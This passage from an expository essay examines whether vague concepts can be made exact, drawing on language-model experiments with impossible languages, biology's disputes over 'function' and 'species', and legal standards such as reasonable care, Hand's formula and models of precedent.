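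Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has a bias towards languages in which words that predict one another are close together. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated this bias with artificial languages of six symbols. They interleaved several independent sequences, as if people were taking turns to say one word each of their own sentences. The last k symbols then don't help predict the next one, and the useful information is further back. For comparison, they put the same sequences one after another. For every k from 1 to 8, GPT-2 came within 1 per cent of the best possible score on both kinds of language, but it took longer on the interleaved ones, and longer still as k increased. So at least in these simple languages, the bias affects how fast GPT-2 learns but not what it can eventually learn.

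All these experiments compare possible languages with impossible ones, but nobody has defined either. Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that linguists have no agreed way to tell them apart, and offer a range of examples instead. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls their ordering of the languages arbitrary, because no theory says how much more impossible one is than another. Perplexity is precise, as were the psychological tests that Carnap described, but it isn't clear yet what differences in perplexity mean for people. *A promise of LLMs* mentions a difference between children and models that perplexity could easily miss. Children change a language that breaks the usual patterns to make it fit, whereas a language model in these experiments scores well only if it reproduces the text it was given.

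### What counts as an explanation

Chomsky thinks a theory explains a language by showing which sentences and which languages are possible, and how a sentence's structure produces its meaning. Such a theory must rule things out, so he considers a model's ability to learn anything a defect. Norvig and Piantadosi care more about how much a theory predicts, including borderline cases and irregularities that a short list of rules would miss.

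Each standard measures something the other misses. A model that predicts the next word very accurately may not explain why "They are flying planes" is ambiguous, and a grammar that explains the ambiguity may not cover most of what people say. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) objects to judging models by how well they fit one theory of language. It would be just as unfair to judge grammars by how well they predict the next word, which linguists didn't design them to do.

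Futrell and Mahowald borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, a description that is true and useful even if it doesn't correspond to any single part of the underlying mechanism. Beliefs are an example. You believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though probably no particular part of your brain stores that belief. Noun phrases may be like this in both brains and neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald also compare grammar to Mendel's laws, which biologists kept after they discovered the structure of DNA.

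On this view, the success of language models counts against the claim that nothing could learn grammar from examples without innate rules specific to language. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that children need such rules because they hear much less language than models are trained on. Bowers and Mitchell say that models need many orders of magnitude more language than infants do. The success of models also doesn't count against formal theories in general, since the models are mathematical objects and researchers rely on concepts such as subject and agreement to find out what the models have learned. Nor does it affect Chomsky's theorem about finite-state machines.

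Linguists might also combine the two approaches. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model prefer natural languages by first training it on data with the kind of structure linguists attribute to those languages. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose changing models step by step, for example by limiting their memory, until they separate the clear cases better. They admit that this will teach us about people only if someone also states how a feature of the model, such as its memory, corresponds to a feature of the human mind, which they call the real challenge.

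## Function and species in biology

Linguists agree on whether most strings of English words are grammatical, and they build their theories from those clear cases. Biologists also rely on clear cases when they use the words "function" and "species", but each word has several definitions, which give different results when applied to real organisms. This usually does little harm, but a 2012 claim by geneticists about how much of the human genome is functional started a dispute that still continues.

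### What the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Biologists say its function is to pump blood, not to make the sound, but the heart does both, so explaining the difference takes some work.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump. This definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse objected that a man may stay obese because his obesity keeps him from exercising, yet preventing exercise isn't the function of obesity. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. On their *selected-effect* account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors. The heart's function is therefore to pump and not to make a thumping sound, because animals whose hearts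 pumped well left more offspring and, as far as anyone knows, a louder thump helped none of them.

Robert Cummins thought that biologists who ask about functions usually want to know how a system works, whatever its history. On the *causal-role* account he published in 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to whichever ability of the whole system we want to explain. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's ability to deliver oxygen, and its sound doesn't. But the sound does contribute to a doctor's ability to detect a leaking valve, so it has a function if we want to explain that ability. Critics complain that by the same reasoning a blood clot could have the function of causing strokes.

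The two accounts also disagree about new traits. Suppose the first dark peppered moth in Manchester settled on a sooty tree, and birds overlooked it. On the causal-role account, its colour already had the function of hiding it. On the selected-effect account, its colour had no function yet, because selection had never favoured dark colour in its ancestors. Its descendants' colour acquired the function later, after birds had eaten enough pale moths. The selected-effect account does better with a heart too diseased to pump. On that account, the heart still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it is failing. On the causal-role account, the heart contributes nothing, so it's harder to say what has gone wrong.

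Millikan defined a trait's function as what natural selection had favoured it for doing, which in Carnap's terms is an explication. William Harvey can't have had this in mind when he worked out in 1628 that the heart drives blood around the body. Millikan's answer to this objection was that she was proposing a theory of what functions are, much as chemists discovered what water is, and not reporting what people have in mind when they use the word.

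### Eighty per cent or eight

The human genome is about three billion letters long, and only about 1 per cent of it codes for proteins. Since the 1970s many biologists have called most of the rest "junk". The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a product, such as a protein, or shows a "reproducible biochemical signature", such as a protein attaching to it. The consortium combined 1,640 data sets from 147 types of cell and found that 80.4 per cent of the genome met this definition in at least one cell type. The journal *Science* ran a news story calling the project's results a eulogy for junk DNA.

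Much of the 80 per cent is DNA that cells copy into RNA. A cell copies a whole gene into RNA and then cuts long stretches, called introns, out of the copy. Introns count as functional under ENCODE's definition even if the cell discards their RNA copies.

In a furious reply in 2013, Dan Graur and colleagues argued that a function needs selection to maintain it, because mutations will otherwise destroy it sooner or later. If 80 per cent of the genome is functional but selection protects only about 10 per cent, the other 70 per cent must have functions that no mutation can harm. They compared this to a television that never breaks down although nobody repairs it. In their view, the consortium had confused functions with mere effects, such as the sound a heart makes.

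*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much DNA selection protects by using insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove letters. In DNA that does nothing, these mutations accumulate at random, so a simple model predicts how far apart neighbouring ones should be. But a comparison of two species' genomes shows more long stretches without any than the model predicts. Selection has presumably removed the insertions and deletions that occurred there, and the size of the excess indicates how much DNA it has protected in both species.

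For humans and mice the answer was about 69 million letters, or 2.2 per cent of the human genome. For humans and horses, whose DNA has diverged less, it was about 111 million. Rands and colleagues concluded that DNA gains and loses functions over time, and they assumed that it does so at a constant rate. The amount that two species still share is then

a·e^(−bd),

where a is the amount in either species today, d is the divergence between them (in mutations per letter of unprotected DNA) and b is the rate of turnover. They estimated b at 2.48 for DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Humans and mice have a divergence of 0.627, so they should share e^(−1.55), or about a fifth, of their functional non-coding DNA. Extending the curve back to d = 0 gives the amount that selection protects in humans now, which is 8.2 per cent of the genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2. The calculation assumes that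 the total stays constant over time, which Rands and colleagues admit they can't formally justify.

| What counts | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| Any biochemical event that ENCODE measured | 80.4% |
| The same, without RNA and the broadest chemical marks | 44.2% |
| DNA that is open to proteins | 15.2% |
| Sites where proteins attach, by ENCODE's strictest measure | 8.5% |
| DNA that selection protects in humans today | 8.2% |
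| DNA that selection has protected in both humans and mice | 2.2% |

The figures of 80 and 8 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. ENCODE estimated how much of the genome has some measurable activity, while Rands and colleagues estimated how much of it consists of sites where a mutation would tend to reduce fitness.

Even the 8.5 and 8.2 per cent in the table refer to different DNA. About 70 million of the roughly 250 million letters that selection protects are not close to any of the genes, RNAs or regulatory sites that Rands and colleagues checked. In ENCODE's data sets on regulatory sites, between 17 and 90 per cent of the sites showed no sign of protection by selection across mammals.

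ENCODE's definition was also looser than Cummins's, because it didn't require an event to contribute to anything. Several of the project's scientists largely accepted this point in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014). They gave the example of GATA1, a protein that must attach to certain stretches of DNA for red blood cells to develop properly. It also attaches to many other places, with no known effect. They wrote that there is "no universal definition of what constitutes function", and that every kind of evidence misses something. Deleting a useful stretch may have no visible effect if another stretch does the same job, and comparisons between species can't detect functions that only humans have. By 2020 the project had narrowed its definition. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, a biochemical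 activity counts only if it has a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome, which is close to Cummins's account.

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "function" and "effect" in genome biology*, suggested that biologists could settle the verbal part of the dispute by agreeing that all DNA has effects but only some of it has functions. Part of the dispute is not verbal. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argued that estimates based on selection are circular. To recognize DNA that selection protects, researchers compare it with unprotected DNA. For this they often use the remains of *transposons*, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome, which they assume do nothing. Rands and colleagues used such remains to measure the divergence between species, but they got similar values from mutations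 that leave a gene's protein unchanged. That answers part of the objection, but the rest depends on what the remains of transposons do, which only experiments can show.

The trouble came from ambiguity rather than vagueness. The consortium defined "functional" near the beginning of its paper, and the definition was exact enough to apply to the genome's three billion letters. But most readers already understood the word to mean "useful to the organism", and many of them read the 80 per cent figure in that sense.

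### What counts as a species

In the *Origin*, Darwin declined to discuss the existing definitions of "species". He wrote that none of them satisfied all naturalists, yet "every naturalist knows vaguely what he means when he speaks of a species". That vague understanding was enough for his argument, because he thought that varieties gradually turn into species and so expected some groups that nobody could classify as one or the other.

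Ernst Mayr gave the best-known definition of a species in 1942. Under his *biological species concept*, a species is a group of natural populations that actually or potentially interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. Lions and tigers can produce cubs together in zoos, but they count as separate species because they don't interbreed in the wild.

One of its many rivals, the *diagnosability* concept, defines a species as the smallest group with a common ancestry whose members all share an inherited trait that nothing else has. Another, the *ecological* concept, defines a species as a lineage with its own niche. The three concepts give different results for organisms that don't mate, for ring species (explained below) and for fossils.

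| | Organisms that don't mate | Ring species | Fossils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Doesn't apply | Contradictory answers | Nobody can observe mating, and ancestors never meet their distant descendants |
| Diagnosability | Applies, but may create a huge number of species | One species or many, depending on whether neighbouring populations have fixed differences | Applies to whatever traits survive in bone or shell |
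| Ecology | Applies | Unclear if the way of life changes gradually | Researchers have to infer the way of life from teeth, rocks and so on |

Dandelions illustrate the first difficulty. Many produce seeds without fertilization, so each plant's offspring are copies of it. Botanists who look for small constant differences between these lines have named more than 200 kinds in Britain alone.

A *ring species* is a chain of populations that curves around an obstacle until its ends meet. The greenish warbler lives in the forests around the Tibetan Plateau. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but in Siberia, where the two ends of the chain overlap, the birds sing different songs and rarely mate with each other. If populations that interbreed belong to the same species, each population belongs with the next, and therefore the first belongs with the last. Yet the first and last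 are isolated from each other. Carnap's temperature based on feeling fails in the same way for a row of water bowls. (The warblers are a slightly untidy example, since later genetic work found that the chain had been broken in places in the past.)

Mayr's concept has difficulties even with animals that mate. Wu (2023), in *What are species and how are they formed?*, points out that often only one sex of the hybrid offspring is sterile, so some genes can still pass between species. Defining isolation as no gene exchange would exclude many groups that biologists accept as species, while allowing very little exchange would require someone to decide how little. Researchers who study reproductive isolation haven't agreed on how to define it, and *Reproductive isolation, speciation, and the value of disagreement* advises them to state their definition in each paper.

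Butlin and Stankowski (2020), in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?*, answer no, arguing that a concept, unlike a hypothesis, cannot be refuted by an exception and should be judged by whether it helps people make sense of nature. Biologists wanted to know why sexually reproducing animals and plants form clusters instead of a continuum, and Mayr's concept directs attention to interbreeding within clusters and barriers between them. It can help answer that question even though it does not cover organisms that reproduce asexually, such as many dandelions.

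### Separating the concept from the evidence

Since 1998 the zoologist Kevin de Queiroz has argued that most of these definitions treat a species as a *lineage*, a population or connected group of populations that evolves separately from others over time. He proposed to make this the whole definition. Reproductive isolation, distinctive traits and a separate way of life would then be evidence that two lineages have separated, and no single one would be required.

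He also explained why the older definitions conflict. When a lineage splits, the two halves don't acquire these properties all at once or in a fixed order. On one island, birds may develop a new beak long before they lose the ability to mate with their relatives, while on another they may stop mating with their relatives before their beaks change. Biologists with different definitions therefore recognize the new species at different times. They agree before the split and long after it, but disagree in the grey zone between.

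According to *Cell types as species*, there is now widespread agreement that the underlying concept of species involves lineages of some kind, although its exact content is still debatable. The proposal explains the old disagreements well, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular group of birds is a species. Populations within a species also evolve separately for a while, and many of them later merge again or die out, so biologists still have to decide how separate a lineage must be, which is more or less the old question.

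### Programs that count populations

With enough DNA, we might hope to answer that question by calculation. Many programs for identifying species use a model of gene ancestry called the *multispecies coalescent*. If we trace two copies of a gene back through the generations, they eventually meet in a common ancestor. In a randomly mating population of N individuals, this takes 2N generations on average. If the copies come from two populations that stopped interbreeding t generations ago, their common ancestor must have lived before the split, so the average is t + 2N.

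Suppose N is 10,000, both before and after the split, and t is 1,000. Then two copies from the same population trace back to a common ancestor 20,000 generations ago on average, and two copies from different populations to one 21,000 generations ago. The time for a single gene varies too much to reveal this difference. But with 10,000 independent genes whose times we knew exactly, we could estimate each average to within about 1 per cent, which is enough to detect a difference of 5 per cent. Real programs have to infer the times from mutations, so they need more data. As researchers sequence more DNA, they can detect more recent and trivial separations.

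The model therefore finds groups that have stopped exchanging genes, which may be species or just isolated populations. Sukumaran and Knowles (2017), in *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation*, suggested that "multipopulation coalescent" would be a better name. They simulated evolution in which isolated populations became species only after a delay, and a widely used program often reported the populations as species. Critics replied, according to *Phylogenetics in space*, that each population in the simulation turned into a species instantly, so no method could have told the two apart. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't do much to defend the programs, because nothing in their model distinguishes a species from an isolated population.

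In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, for example, two programs based on the coalescent strongly supported dividing giraffes into three species, and a third program favoured five. In the 21 stretches of DNA examined, only two of the five groups had any mutation that all their members shared and no other giraffes had.

Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021), in *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, tried to repair the method. Their program, DELINEATE, assumes that isolated populations become species at some rate σ. The chance that this doesn't happen during a time τ is

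e^(−στ).

Suppose σ is 0.5 per million years. Two populations that split a million years ago have two million years of separate evolution between them, one million in each population, so the chance that they are still one species is e^(−0.5 × 2), or about 37 per cent.

To estimate σ, a researcher must tell the program which familiar populations belong to the same species and which don't. If all the examples are of populations that belong together, the estimate of σ is zero, and the program lumps everything into one species. If all the examples are of separate species, σ is infinite, and every population becomes a species. With examples of both kinds, the program applies the researcher's own standard to the unfamiliar populations. Sukumaran and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method doesn't impose a definition of species. It also means that the mathematics can't replace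 an expert's informal judgement.

### How biologists use the word

Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, surveyed researchers and found that two respondents chosen at random would most likely disagree about the nature of species. Experience made no difference. Respondents who had similar training and research interests, or who studied the same organisms, disagreed less. According to The New York Times (2024), the respondents used 16 different approaches.

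Conix, Cuypers and colleagues (2023) later tested whether these differences affect decisions. In *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in gray-area taxa*, they showed 447 taxonomists short abstracts announcing a new plant, frog and flatworm, all invented and meant to be borderline. Each taxonomist saw one of several versions of each abstract and said whether they agreed that the group was a species.

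On average, 28 per cent took the minority view, fewer than Conix and colleagues had expected. The share ranged from 18 to 46 per cent depending on the version. When respondents named their preferred concepts, 28 per cent chose diagnosability, 25 per cent interbreeding, and 24 per cent a concept based on separately evolving lineages. With these shares, two respondents picked at random would prefer different concepts at least three-quarters of the time.

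But their preferences hardly affected their decisions. People who shared a concept disagreed about the cases nearly as much as people who didn't. In one version of the flatworm abstract, the new species still exchanged genes with another group, which should disqualify it under Mayr's definition. Even so, an estimated 63 per cent of Mayr's supporters accepted it, and the exchange of genes affected their decisions about as much as everyone else's. The type of evidence mattered much more. In the frog case, a difference in DNA persuaded many more people than extra details of anatomy.

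The respondents were volunteers judging invented organisms, often outside their specialities, from descriptions of about 150 words. Still, people who keep real lists of species behave similarly. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* asked the expert groups that assess extinction risk how they decide what to assess. Nearly all of the more than 100 groups answered, but only the bird authority and a few of the mammal groups said they based their decisions on a particular species concept. The plant and invertebrate groups reported no disputes about classification.

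### Several concepts or one loose one

"Function" and "species" may survive without agreed definitions because each word stands for several reasonably exact concepts. Researchers in different fields use different concepts, and they misunderstand each other only when a word is carried from one field to another. An encyclopedia article published by the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) takes this view of species. Taxonomists, ecologists and evolutionary biologists all use the same Latin names for the units they study, but the units may not be the same. Stankowski and Ravinet's finding that similar researchers disagree less is what we would expect if each field had its own concept.

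The other explanation is that each word stands for one loose concept, which is useful partly because it is loose. *‘Species’ without species* (2021) defends a version of this view, arguing that the various uses of "species" interact and that the word does more than name units in nature. For example, it helps biologists organize research on how populations diverge, even where divergence hasn't produced clearly separate species. The experiment by Conix and colleagues supports this explanation. If taxonomists were applying several exact concepts, each taxonomist's preferred concept should have predicted their decisions, but it hardly did.

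We can compare the explanations by imagining that biologists replaced each word with a separate term for each of its definitions. They would lose little by replacing "function". Geneticists could report that 80 per cent of the genome is biochemically active and that selection protects 8 per cent, which would have prevented most of the dispute over ENCODE. They would still want to study how biochemical activity and selection are connected, since Rands and colleagues found that protected DNA is especially common at the sites ENCODE had mapped, but they could do that just as easily with two terms.

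Replacing "species" would be more disruptive. A conservation agency needs a single list of species and has to combine work by people who studied songs, bones and DNA, often without saying which definition they used. Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana (2021) suggest in *Species, Concepts of* that the rank of species is probably a man-made cut-off, which biologists can perhaps agree on in order to communicate about conservation, health and farming. Ornithologists have used four competing lists of the world's birds, which differ on many borderline cases. Conix and colleagues report that the keepers of those lists have been merging them by putting the disputed cases to a vote.

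## Reasonable care and other legal standards

Taxonomists can leave a doubtful species undecided for years, but a judge has to decide whether a driver was careless, because one side is claiming money from the other. Lawmakers can prepare for such questions with a rule or a standard. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, fixes in advance what people must do. A *standard*, such as "drive with reasonable care", states a general test, and people work out what it requires case by case.

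In negligence law, which deals with careless harm, the standard of reasonable care has outlasted some famous attempts to replace it with something more exact, even though a rule may look like the formalized version of a standard.

### No vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. He said the rule plainly covers cars, but perhaps not bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that the nature of language limits how much guidance general words can give. He called this open texture, borrowing the term from Waismann, who had used it for the possibility of new cases that existing usage doesn't settle.

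Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles. As the legal philosopher Brian Bix explains, Hart would start from the plain case, an ordinary car, and compare the toy with it. Which similarities matter depends on what the ban is for, and the people who wrote it may never have thought about toys. In that case, Hart said, whoever decides has to choose between a quiet park and the children's enjoyment. That choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

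An ambulance, one of many variations listed in Pierre Schlag's *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), raises a different problem. It is clearly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would want the ban to keep it from reaching a jogger who has had a heart attack.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Hart's opponent Lon Fuller (1958) imagined some local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought we can't tell whether the ban applies without asking what it is for. He said easy cases also depend on the ban's purpose. We exclude a noisy car without thinking, but only because it would defeat any purpose the ban is likely to have, such as quiet or safety.

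Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the truck is not an ideal example, because one could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Fuller's other example avoids this difficulty. A law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. By the law's wording, only the passenger is guilty, but the law was evidently aimed at people like the other man.

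Schauer argues that Fuller's examples work only because words have meanings that don't depend on a rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the ban on vehicles. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what judges should do when the words are clear and the result is bad. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man had murdered his grandfather, who had named him in his will. The majority and the dissent both accepted that the words of New York's statute allowed him to inherit, but the majority refused to let him.

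### The prudent man

A standard avoids this conflict by asking for the sensible result directly, but people may then complain that they can't tell what it requires. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) made this complaint. He had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Damp hay can catch fire by itself, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks. He was insured, and said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages.

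The trial judge, John Patteson, told the jury that the defendant had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been. The jury found against him. His lawyers argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a standard, and that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. They also quoted Patteson, who had said in a case about bills of exchange that he never could understand what ought to make a prudent man suspicious. They added that the courts had abandoned the prudent man standard in that branch of law and returned to one closer to honesty.

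Chief Justice Tindal answered that the defendant's test would be even vaguer, because people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet. He also rejected the objection that the standard was hard to apply, saying that juries had always managed it.

Tindal's answer shows that juries can reach a verdict, but not that two juries would reach the same one. The haystack was an easy case, because the defendant had five weeks of warnings and a cheap remedy. Although nobody had defined "prudent", Tindal did narrow the standard in one respect. After 1837, a defendant could no longer escape liability by showing that he had done his best with limited intelligence.

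### How "inherently dangerous" grew and gave way

Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described this kind of refinement in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). A judge notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule the old case seems to stand for, and applies it to the new one. Levi argued that the rule changes as judges apply it, because every decision adds an example that later judges must consider. He illustrated this with the liability of manufacturers.

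In the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer normally owed compensation only to the person who had bought the product from him. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court made an exception for a mislabeled poison. The manufacturer had sold it to a druggist, who sold it to a customer. The court held the manufacturer liable because the mistake had put human life in "imminent danger". Lawyers came to speak of an exception for "inherently dangerous" things, and then had to decide which things qualified. The table shows some of the court's later decisions.

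| Year | Product | Maker liable to people other than the buyer? | Important facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Poison with a false label | Yes | It was likely to injure anyone who got it |
| 1870 | Wheel for a circular saw | No | The buyer knew about the defect, and the wheel lasted five years |
| 1873 | Steam boiler | No | The buyer had tested it |
| 1882 | Painter's scaffold | Yes | The builder knew that the painter's workers would use it |
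| 1909 | Large coffee urn | Yes | It could injure many people if badly made |
| 1916 | Car | Yes | It could go 50 miles an hour and had seats for three |

Unlike a poison, which is dangerous even when properly made, a scaffold or a coffee urn is dangerous only when badly made. Once the category of inherently dangerous products included coffee urns, the word "inherently" no longer helped anyone classify new products.

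*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) began when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and threw Donald MacPherson out of his car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and hadn't inspected it properly, and MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer. The trial judge told the jury that a car is not inherently dangerous. Judge Benjamin Cardozo upheld the verdict for MacPherson anyway, saying it didn't matter whether one called the danger inherent or imminent. He held that a maker must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and if the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

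Levi saw three stages in this history. Judges first formed the category, then treated it as more or less fixed while they sorted new products into or out of it, and finally dropped it when the sorting had made its name only misleading. The result resembles a Carnapian explication, since the new concept was more useful than the old one and similar enough to it. But nobody had planned the change, and the judges changed which products the category covered long before they changed the wording.

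The precedents didn't force Cardozo's conclusion. A federal court had held that the exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* did not cover cars, and New York's chief judge dissented in *MacPherson*, objecting that the decision went further than any earlier one. Cardozo also deliberately left questions open, such as whether the maker of the wheel owed MacPherson the same duty as Buick. An English judge had proposed a general definition in 1883, and Cardozo warned that, like most such attempts, it "may involve errors of inclusion and of exclusion".

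### Hand's formula

The best-known mathematical account of negligence comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew loosened a line between two rows of barges in New York harbour, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. If he had been on board, he probably couldn't have stopped it from breaking loose, but he would have noticed the leak, and tugs with pumps were close enough to save the barge. The court had to decide whether the owner should have had someone on board.

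Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, went through thirteen earlier cases about absent bargees, starting in 1843. In one, the court blamed a vessel whose bargee had gone ashore for breakfast. In another, it excused a barge whose bargee had been away from 9 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. Hand concluded that no general rule existed, and explained why. The owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of taking precautions. The owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution for which

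B < P × L.

Suppose it costs $30 to keep a bargee on board overnight, and a drifting barge does $20,000 of damage. On a calm night the chance that the barge breaks away is 1 in 1,000, so P × L is $20 and the bargee can go home. In a storm it is 1 in 100, so P × L is $200 and he should stay.

P × L should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If a bargee could prevent only a tenth of the expected damage in the storm, paying $30 for him would save just $20. Hand applied this limit in words. He reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking by a third, but he didn't reduce it for the collision, which the bargee couldn't have prevented.

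The formula also helps explain the verdict about the haystack. The neighbour valued his cottages at £500. If taking the stack down would have cost £5, for example, the defendant was negligent when the chance of a fire destroying the cottages was above 1 per cent. The defendant's neighbours evidently thought it was.

But Hand put no numbers into his formula. He wrote that a barge must not be the bargee's "prison", and it's hard to put a number on that burden. He ruled narrowly, holding only that the owner should have had a bargee on board during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. This bargee had made up a story to explain his absence. Hand left open whether anyone had to be on board at night.

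Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand wrote that attempts to quantify these factors are illusory and, at best, draw attention to the factor that may decide the case. Richard Posner, the judge who did most to promote the formula, admitted in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that the parties don't usually give juries the information needed to apply it. American judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention the formula. Jurors may even dislike the formula. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, people eligible for jury service tended to punish a car company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save.

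The formula relates three quantities exactly, but someone still has to find their values. It is most useful for showing which facts matter. A lawyer who knows the formula will ask how bad the storm was and how crowded the harbour was, though Hand's predecessors had asked about both without it.

### Stop, get out and look

Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to make reasonable care exact in a different way. He thought that once judges know what care requires in a common situation, they should state it as a rule and stop asking juries. In *Baltimore and Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Nathan Goodman's widow sued after a train killed him as he drove his truck over a crossing. A building had blocked his view of the track until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A jury awarded her damages, but the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Holmes wrote for the court that a driver must stop and get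 out of his vehicle to look if he can't otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near.

In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), John Pokora stopped his truck at a crossing in Illinois where parked boxcars hid the main track. He looked and listened, heard nothing, drove slowly forward, and a train hit him. The lower courts followed *Goodman* and ruled against him because he hadn't got out. Cardozo, by then on the Supreme Court, reversed the decision, explaining that getting out is often useless and sometimes dangerous. The driver has to walk back to his truck, climb in and start moving. If that takes 20 seconds, a train at 30 miles an hour covers almost 900 feet, so the track may no longer be clear. Cardozo limited Holmes's rule and sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Pokora had taken reasonable care.

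Holmes's instruction clearly applied to Pokora, who couldn't see the track from his truck, so his case wasn't penumbral like that of the toy car in the park. But the instruction was bad advice at many crossings. Holmes had generalized from one accident, in which getting out might well have helped, to crossings with different numbers of tracks, sightlines and train speeds. Cardozo concluded that courts should be cautious about turning standards of conduct into rules of law, especially where ordinary experience hasn't already produced a settled practice.

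### When a rule is worth its cost

The failure of one rule doesn't show that rules are worse than standards in general. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. By Kaplow's definition, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules are usually more expensive to create, because someone has to investigate the subject in advance. Standards are usually more expensive to use, because each person who wants to obey one, and each court that applies it, has to work out what it means.

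Suppose it costs $1 million to write a good rule and $100,000 to write a standard. Working out what the law requires costs $100 each time under the rule and $1,000 under the standard. The rule saves $900 per use, so it recovers its extra $900,000 after 1,000 uses. A speed limit is worth writing because millions of people drive down the same kinds of road every day, but a detailed code for mooring barges beside a wartime pier might be used too rarely to justify the expense.

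Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This favours rules even when a court could apply a standard perfectly, because the court would apply it only after the harm had been done.

He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated laws. The ban on vehicles covers ambulances because it is short, not because it is a rule, and the council could add an exception. So examples like Fuller's, which compare a crude rule with a judge's careful reflection, make rules look worse than they need to be. But lawmakers can only write exceptions for cases they have thought of. If they expect many surprises, a good rule may take much more work than its first draft.

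In these terms, Holmes was probably right that crossing accidents were common enough to deserve a rule. His mistake was to make one without the necessary investigation. The Supreme Court had only a single accident before it and no survey of crossings.

### A formal model of precedent

Another approach leaves "reasonable care" undefined and formalizes how judges reason from one case to the next. The philosopher John Horty developed two influential models of this kind. They usually describe a case as a set of *factors* together with an outcome, where each factor is a typical fact that favours either the plaintiff or the defendant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) describes cases in the same way to test the legal reasoning of language models.

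In Horty's *result model*, a precedent decides a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. If the plaintiff won, the new case must contain every factor that favoured the plaintiff in the precedent and no additional factors that favour the defendant.

For example, we might describe the scaffold case of 1882 with two factors for the plaintiff: the product was dangerous if badly made, and its maker knew that other people would use it. Someone who falls from a badly made ladder must win if both factors are present and no factor favours the ladder's maker. MacPherson's case had both factors too, but Buick could say that it had bought the wheel from a reputable company, which had supplied 80,000 others without a known defect. The scaffold builder had no such excuse, so the model leaves the court free to decide MacPherson's case either way.

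Horty's *reason model* also uses the reason that the earlier court gave. Suppose a plaintiff had factors A and B, the defendant had factor C, and the court ruled for the plaintiff because of A. The court has decided that A outweighs C. If a later case has only A and C, the plaintiff must win under the reason model, whereas the result model allows either ruling because the new plaintiff lacks B. If the later defendant also has a new factor D, the court may distinguish the case and rule for the defendant.

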